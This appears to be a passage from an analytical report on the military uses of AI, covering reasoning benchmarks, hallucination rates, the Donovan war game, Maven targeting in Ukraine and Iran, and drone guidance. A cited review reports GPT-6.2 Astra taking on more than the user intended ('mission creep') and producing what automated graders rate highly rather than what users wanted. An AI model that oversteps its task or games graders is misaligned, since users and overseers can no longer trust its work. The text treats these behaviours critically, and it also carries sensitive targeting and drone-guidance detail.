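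But practice on similar games can't teach a model the rules of a private one. The designers made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones, so a model had to discover each game's rules during play. The designers also checked for overlap by testing whether one program could solve two games at half the length of two separate programs. CLIP's results with drawings are plausibly similar, since it needed to train on drawings but not on the particular drawing in the test. Models can therefore do more than repeat what they have memorized, but they may still need experience with the general kind of problem.

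Staff work might be of this kind, since the web has plenty of military manuals, histories and published orders. We can't tell from the games whether that is enough experience.

### Answers that somebody can check

The Foundation said that automating a field with reasoning models requires a model with enough knowledge of the field and an exact way to tell whether an answer is correct. Later results have weakened the first requirement more than the second, because they come from games that show clearly when the player has won a level. The rules of these games also stay fixed, and nothing happens until the player acts.

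Mathematics is the most impressive case. Faisal notes that the ARC Prize team connected the game results with AI's proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had failed to solve those problems for generations, so unfamiliarity alone evidently no longer stops AI. But a mathematician or a program can check a proof line by line, and a model can discard a bad idea as soon as a step fails.

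A program can check some staff work, such as whether a convoy has enough fuel, whether two units are due on the same bridge at the same time, or whether an order contradicts a standing rule. The answers to other questions, such as where an enemy brigade will be tomorrow, arrive too late to be useful. Even after the battle, people may still disagree about how good a plan was.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) uses economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Identifying an enemy vehicle is a puzzle, since someone can in principle verify the answer and retrain the model if it was wrong. Enemy intent and future operations are mysteries. Whether a plan succeeded doesn't establish whether it was the best one available or rested on sound reasoning.

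Chance makes plans even harder to judge by their results. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a plan that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time takes nearly 400 trials of each, but a commander gets only one. Developers face the same problem when they train a model. They can reward it for millions of correct proofs or winning moves, but they have no comparable supply of plans of known quality.

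An opponent also adds uncertainty that no model can remove. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares some military predictions to guessing an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. If the opponent chooses at random, the best predictor is right a third of the time. The comparison is extreme, because a real enemy has habits and constraints that a model might detect. But an enemy that knows a model is being used to predict its moves has a reason to become less predictable.

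A language model also has to understand what its user wants if it is to apply a commander's intent to a case the commander never mentioned. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also describes "mission creep", in which it takes on more than the user intended. These are one reviewer's judgments and other users' reactions, not a controlled test. The same model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but each game there has a definite way to win and no user whose wishes the model could misread.

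### Guessing when the answer is missing

A game corrects a wrong guess with the next move, but an officer who asks where an enemy battalion has its headquarters may act on a wrong answer before anyone finds the mistake. The test company Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess at factual questions they can't answer. It calls this the hallucination rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

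In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The 59% measures how often Astra guessed when it couldn't answer correctly, not how many of its answers were wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the other 40. It gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, so about 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. If it guessed wrong on only 10% of those 40, about 6% of its answers would be wrong, even though it still answered only 60 questions correctly.

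More knowledge makes such errors rarer, but it doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to decline questions it can't answer. In the same tests, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second among all models for factual accuracy. The questions are general, so the rate may differ for military subjects, and a model that can search a current database has less need to guess. The test also doesn't measure how confident the model sounds. Even so, a model that often answers when it should decline has much the same fault as the missile detector in Simpson's test, which gave no useful warning of its errors.

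Better models may make this harder to manage, because a staff that has seen many good answers in a row is unlikely to check the next one. Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that for this reason AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

### Donovan in a war game

In late May 2025, war gamers at the U.S. Army War College used Donovan, a language-model chatbot from Scale AI, for staff work in a week-long game played with secret information. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that it could not do some essential planning tasks. When players asked for movement times, it guessed a number instead of calculating one. It could not reason reliably about geography, and it retained earlier exchanges only if someone managed its memory.

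Suppose eight columns of vehicles, each 6 kilometers long, drive 90 kilometers along one road at 30 kilometers an hour, with ten-minute gaps between columns. The first vehicle arrives after 3 hours. Each column takes 12 minutes to pass, so the last vehicle arrives after 180 + 8 × 12 + 7 × 10 minutes, or 5 hours and 46 minutes. The arithmetic is simple, but a guess of four and a half hours would look reasonable, and a commander who relied on it would expect the whole force to be in position while part of it was still on the road.

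Wilcox and Pfaff attribute the problem to generative AI in general, since most such systems produce probable text and have no built-in ability to calculate. That description fit many products in 2025, but it is a poor guide to models of late 2026, which can write and run a program for the calculation if the surrounding software allows it, as GPT-6 Astra did for its maze. It also looks as if better software could largely fix the weak memory, given how much the ARC-AGI-3 scores rose when models kept their reasoning.

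It is less certain how well the models handle geography, because grid puzzles leave out the weak bridges, mud and refugees that can affect a real route. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 79 on an early test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. Artificial Analysis says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can now do most of the test's basic tasks, and it is adding harder ones. These results don't replace a new trial on military maps.

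The Donovan case is limited evidence about foundation models. It concerns one product in one game, and the commentary doesn't name the underlying model, give any scores, or include a comparison with a staff that worked without the system. The case is better evidence about procurement. The program that paid for Donovan's licenses couldn't pay for improvements, so the faults the players found went uncorrected. An army can easily end up with a system well behind what the same technology can do elsewhere. The War College planned another war game for the new Western Hemisphere Command in spring 2026, partly to set standards for evaluating such systems.

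Donovan was also sold for a very wide range of work, which makes any such evaluation difficult. Probasco and colleagues warn against a general-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies units, analyzes intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to vehicles. They recommend a defined set of tested tasks. But these models are a possible answer to the shortage of data partly because they can take on tasks that nobody prepared for. An army that permits only tested tasks gives up some of that benefit, but without that limit it will use the model on problems for which the model has no record of performance.

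### Scoring a plan

A military staff normally drafts several possible plans, called courses of action (COAs), for the commander to compare. Gallitelli examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts them automatically. The hard part of testing such a system is deciding which plan is better. Experienced officers could rate plans without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, but their ratings would measure how convincing the plans look, and language models are good at writing convincingly.

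Testing the plans in a simulated war gives definite results and allows as many trials as anyone wants. This turns a mystery into a puzzle, but only inside the simulation. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Gallitelli quotes a 1988 congressional publication which found that one well-known combat model could not predict a real conflict, because there were no reliable numbers for leadership, morale and tactical skill. A plan that wins in such a simulation may therefore lose in the field, much as a detector trained on computer-generated images of tanks can fail on photographs.

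A model that searches hard for a high score may also exploit the way a simulation keeps score. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an automated grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. U.S. units did something similar in Vietnam, where the military measured progress by counting enemy dead. They exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and Gallitelli cites a later survey in which only 2% of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure.

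A war-game test would be more convincing if the model had never seen the scenario and the testers scored its plans in several simulations with different assumptions about morale, supply and the enemy's reactions. A plan that wins in only one simulation probably depends on that simulation's flaws. Human staffs should face the same scenarios with the same information and time, because a model's plan that fails half the time may still be better than a human staff's. The testers should also change the situation halfway through, such as by removing a bridge or giving the enemy a new weapon, and record how long the model and the staff each take to revise their plans.

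## What deployed systems in Ukraine and Iran show

Armies have now used AI in at least two real wars, which pose many difficulties for it that simulated wars leave out. The best-documented system is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It has grown into the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform built by Palantir. American forces used it to help Ukraine after Russia's invasion in 2022, and again in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026.

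### Maven's detectors outside the desert

Maven's first models were narrow detectors trained mostly on drone video of the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that when the models were first used in Somalia, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. The software later proved somewhat useful. During one raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

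The detectors improved in desert conditions but failed when the military used them elsewhere. Manson told The Wire China that in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background mostly green, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the models couldn't recognize tanks, or anything in snow, and couldn't tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The American team then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, the companies that supplied the models retrained them, and scores began to recover.

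Bloomberg published more figures in 2024, which The Kyiv Independent summarizes. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%.

| Conditions | Reported accuracy of Maven's detectors |
|---|---|
| Philippines | 30% or lower |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | 10% to 30% |
| Overall, published in 2024 | About 60% |
| Snow, published in 2024 | About 30% |

These figures, and the need to collect new images before retraining, support all three of the skeptics' objections, at least for narrow models. The snow figure also suggests that retraining had not solved the problem two years into the war.

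The comparison with soldiers is less reliable. Manson says the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy. The published summaries don't include the method behind the soldiers' 84% overall accuracy or a figure for soldiers in snow, so that 84% can't fairly be compared with Maven's 30% in snow. The 2024 percentages, which Air Force Times was still quoting in 2026, are for detectors rather than the language models that the Pentagon has since added.

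The newest evidence concerns ships. In 2023 the military began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data. On a boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can disrupt tracking. More images of destroyers don't solve that problem, but a second camera might.

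### Five thousand targets a day

The Pentagon has been much more open about Maven's speed. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Steckler, 2026), cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. The paper reports that adding Anthropic's Claude, which streamlined the operators' work, raised the number to 5,000 a day.

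Neither Steckler nor GZERO Media (2026), which gives similar figures, defines "processing" a target. It evidently doesn't mean striking one, since U.S. forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

The increase from 1,000 to 5,000 is also weak evidence that a foundation model can recognize things in an unfamiliar theater. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets through computer vision. The Decoder gives Claude a larger role, reporting that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts could both be right if Claude drew up or ranked a list from what other software and analysts had found. In that case, narrow models and people still did much of the recognizing.

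A system's throughput, the number of cases it handles, can rise while it gets a larger share of them wrong. Suppose 5% of proposed targets are mistakes, and 50 reviewers work 12 hours a day. At 1,000 targets a day, each reviewer can spend 36 minutes per target. If they catch 80% of the mistakes, 10 get through. At 5,000 targets a day, each reviewer has about 7 minutes per target. If they then catch only 60% of the mistakes, 100 get through, which is ten times as many errors from five times as many targets.

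Those numbers are invented, but reviewers do face this pressure. According to GZERO Media, Manson thinks the process now moves so fast that cross-checking is becoming harder. One officer in her book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Speed could instead reduce errors if the military spent the time it saved on checking, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

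### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children. It is the most closely examined targeting error of the war, but the Pentagon has been slow to publish its findings. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026).

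The leaked accounts mostly agree that the basic mistake was an out-of-date target entry. Just Security describes a preliminary military inquiry that traced the strike to a Defense Intelligence Agency entry that still listed the site as a military target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare old images with new ones had little reason to doubt the agency's entry. An analyst had noticed the changes years earlier. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, says others missed the analyst's note and the relevant computer systems were not connected.

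A later Bloomberg investigation, summarized in the partisan newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), gave AI a larger role. Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. The newsletter's headline overstates the evidence, because AI was one of four causes the officials named and the review itself had not been released.

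Minab is better evidence about outdated labels than about brittleness in the usual sense, because none of these accounts describes a vision model that mistook a school for a barracks. A target list is a set of labels people have attached to places, and this building's label was once correct. A model that relies on the list will repeat its errors however well it recognizes buildings, and a faster system will repeat them sooner. If one entry in a thousand were out of date, a campaign of 13,000 strikes would include about 13 such errors.

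The case can also support using more AI. Comparing thousands of old and new satellite images is tedious for people, and a program could have checked every site on the list for a new wall or gate. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, apparently agrees. It has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. But this helps only if someone has time to review what the program finds, and the staffing cuts and faster pace would have made that harder.

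Other errors may not be publicly known. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that the White House called every target legitimate, while news organizations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Critics blamed overreliance on AI, but this is only a suspicion without a record of how the military chose each target.

### What AI guidance does on a drone

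Ukraine and Russia each make millions of drones a year, most of them small first-person-view (FPV) drones that a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. The pilot often loses contact just before impact, because the enemy jams the radio signal or the drone drops below the radio horizon. Steckler cites a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which estimated that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

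One of the main aids is terminal guidance. The pilot finds the target and selects it on the screen, and software keeps the drone flying toward it if the link breaks. In a simple version, the program stores the small patch of image around the target. In the next video frame it compares that patch, T, with each nearby patch, P, and picks the one with the smallest total difference

Σ(T − P)²

added up over all the pixels. It then steers to keep that patch in the center of the picture, stores the new patch and repeats the process many times a second.

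This simple tracker doesn't need to recognize tanks. Its only example of the target is the picture from a moment ago, so it has no training set to go out of date. It can fail if smoke covers the target or a similar vehicle passes in front, but a move from desert to snow matters little as long as the target stands out from the ground. This kind of terminal guidance therefore avoids most of the brittleness problem, because the pilot identifies the target. Steckler points out that American weapons used similar methods for decades before modern AI.

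The gain is still large in practice. Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $300. If a drone without it costs $700 and 15% get through, an army spends about $4,700 for each drone that reaches a target. If 75% get through with the module, it spends about $1,300. Not every drone that arrives destroys a vehicle, so the cost per vehicle destroyed is higher, and Steckler adds that the strikes remain imprecise.

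The CSIS figures are also an estimate, not a trial result. Units that get the modules first may have better pilots or attack easier targets. Such differences could explain part of the improvement from 15% to 75%, but probably not all of it.

Drones that find their own targets have done much less well. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate, but developers have more reason to overstate their products' performance than to understate it. Manson says American attempts to put automatic target recognition on drones have not succeeded either. The Maven team adapted algorithms made for satellite images, but it had trouble fitting them to many kinds of drone, and the algorithms arrived late. Both the models and organizational problems contributed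 to those failures.

Swarms, in which drones coordinate with each other, are also less advanced than publicity suggests. In January 2026, Fourth Law's chief executive described the state of swarming as "overstated". At least one pilot still controls each swarm.

Besides camouflage, drones have to deal with both armies' inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, fake bunkers, smokescreens, and cloaks that hide body heat from thermal cameras. Wrecks act as unintended decoys, as Maven's trouble with turretless tanks showed. If a field holds ten working tanks and ten wrecks or decoys, and a detector labels all twenty as tanks, half its reports are useless even though it has found every working tank.

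Nobody has published how often decoys fool models compared with people, so these wars don't show whether a foundation model would be harder to deceive than a person. A model on board the drone would have the advantage of using full-quality video, while the pilot sometimes gets a poorer picture because units reduce the quality of the video they transmit to make the signal harder for the enemy to detect.

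### Ukraine's archive of combat video

Stefanick and Whitty thought that labeled combat data would stay scarce, and Ukraine is the best test of that claim. Oleksandr Dmitriev founded OCHI, a nonprofit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 Ukrainian drone crews. He told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected two million hours since 2022. Steckler illustrates the shortage of military data by contrast with Waymo, the driverless car company, whose latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving where its cars will operate. By length alone, Ukraine had about four times as much video of the places where its drones would operate.

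But labeling just one frame for every second of that archive would mean labeling 7.2 billion frames. At ten seconds a frame, that is 20 million hours of work, or a year's work for 10,000 people. Nobody needs to label everything, because neighboring frames are nearly identical, but labeling even a small fraction is a large job. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who labeled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone.

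A foundation model could also learn from the unlabeled part of the video, as Inkawhich's models did with radar images. The video may already contain some labels, because a pilot who locks on to a vehicle marks where a target is. These labels don't identify the model of tank, and they include the pilot's mistakes.

It is less clear how quickly the data can be updated when the enemy changes its behavior. In the podcast, Manson says the Americans had companies retrain Maven's algorithms overnight in early 2022. In her interview with The Wire China, she says the recovery "took time", which could be damaging in the opening days of a war. Both statements can be true if the training took a night and collecting the satellite images took longer. A pretrained model that needs a few dozen examples of a new vehicle instead of thousands would mainly shorten the collecting. It would help less with the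 enemy's next change, since the long tank column outside Kyiv provided few examples of the netting and decoys that came later.

In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's new defense minister, said the country would set up a system for allies to train their own models on its combat data. How useful that data is to an ally depends on where the ally expects to fight. For Estonia or Poland, it shows the likely enemy's equipment in a similar climate, including snow. Armies elsewhere may also face Soviet-designed vehicles, but against different backgrounds. The archive has little data on the Chinese destroyers that would matter in a war over Taiwan, which is why the United States started its own collection in 2023.

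So the scarcity objection now applies only to particular countries and wars. Ukraine no longer lacks raw video of Russian forces, but an army that has not yet fought its next enemy still lacks video of that enemy, and Ukraine's archive can fill the gap only where the two wars are similar.

### Large models on small computers

Steckler makes the strongest current case that technical limits persist. He thinks the detectors usually fitted to drones recognize fixed categories of equipment reasonably well but have stopped improving much on the leading benchmarks. Telling a wreck from a working tank, or a soldier from a farmer, requires a model that can use context, but models that combine images with language are mostly confined to simulations and demonstrations. Drones are therefore usually limited to narrow models, although they need broader ones to cope with changing conditions.

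Limits on size, weight and power restrict which models a drone can run. The best object detectors that run on edge devices, meaning small computers on the equipment itself, do about 30% worse than the laboratory versions. If that is a relative loss, a detector that scores 60 in the laboratory scores about 42 on the drone. Reasoning models are also far too slow. The faster of the two leading models took 14 seconds per image on Roboflow's detection test, and a drone flying at 25 meters a second covers 350 meters in that time. Sending the video to a large computer elsewhere would help, but it requires the radio link that the enemy is jamming.

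Steckler also argues that the United States makes poor use of its own data. An Army project manager said in 2024 that the service's data were in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabeled, and a Navy official said warships saved only tiny percentages of the data they produced. This argument is weaker than the one about onboard computers, because money and management could correct the military's failure to store and sort its data.

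Steckler's comparison with driverless cars has a similar limit, because an army may accept that a quarter of its cheap drones miss, while a taxi company must avoid almost every accident. He acknowledges this difference in safety standards. Waymo still employs people to advise its cars in difficult situations, even on roads the company has checked and with far larger computers than a small drone can carry. Steckler infers that combat will be harder still, and the conditions surely will be. But he expects that sustained research may remove many of the technical limits.

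The 30% figure measures lost accuracy, not lost robustness. When engineers shrink a large model, it might keep most of its ability to work in snow, or it might lose that ability first. Which happens probably depends on how they shrink it.

One method, quantization, stores the model's weights less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a small onboard computer can hold. Four bits allow 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is rounded to 0.2. Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers.

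There is some reason to worry that compression makes models less robust. Sara Hooker and colleagues found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) that removing many of an image classifier's weights could leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged but disproportionately harm its performance on unusual and noisy images and rare kinds of example, where an army most needs a robust model. Those classifiers were narrow, however, and a large pretrained model may have more capacity to spare. Distillation carries a related risk because the small model learns only from the images its makers choose. If those images include no snow, the small model is not guaranteed to perform as well in snow as the large one.

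The evidence on the other side is limited but encouraging. Frieder's compressed language model still did well on unfamiliar games, though it ran on a full graphics card and was tested on games rather than video. In Saxena's tests of damaged images, the smallest Qwen model had severe losses no more often than the largest. That model was small from the start, so the result doesn't show what compression does.

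A direct test would compare a compressed foundation model with a small detector that has the same accuracy on familiar images, say 60%. If the compressed model scores 50% in snow and the small detector 35%, the benefit of pretraining has survived compression. If both score 35%, the army has paid for a large model that, once compressed, handles snow no better than an ordinary narrow one.

The limits Steckler describes are strongest for small weapons that must act alone and much weaker for analysts who plan strikes at a headquarters, which has a reliable network and the room and power for large computers. Steckler chose drones because they are among the hardest cases, and he expects software-only tools to be simpler to build and spread. Maven already runs language models alongside its detectors.

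### Gaps in the public record

Governments and companies decide most of what outsiders learn about these systems. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests for years and that its budget is secret. He also wonders whether officials sometimes gave Manson a curated view. Insiders also told her about the failures in Somalia, the Philippines and Ukraine, so what she heard wasn't all favorable. But the military has good reasons to publish throughput, which is easy to boast about, and to withhold current accuracy figures, which an enemy could use to work out which conditions to hide in.

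Even complete records would leave it unclear what caused a success. In 2022 the U.S. 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help pass Ukraine the locations of possible targets, often 70 on a busy day and 267 on the busiest. In the same period the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS rocket launchers, which made those targets easier to hit. Any rise in Russian losses might have come from better detection, better rockets, or Russian mistakes, and there was no similar front where Ukraine had the rockets but not Maven to use as a comparison.

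Maven also combines many systems. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists computer-vision detections, planning tools and generative AI among its baseline capabilities, and Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds. If it correctly locates a launcher in Iran, the success may be due to a narrow detector, an intercepted radio message, a language model that connected the two, or an analyst who already knew the location. Counts of successful strikes or errors can't show which of these was responsible.

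Simple tests could answer some of these questions. A drone unit could randomly choose which flights use terminal guidance. If the effect is as large as CSIS estimated, about ten flights with guidance and ten without would usually be enough to detect it. Ukraine could also compare a narrow detector with a foundation model without risking any drones, by running both on recorded video from a part of the front that neither had trained on, with the snow, wrecks and decoys left in.
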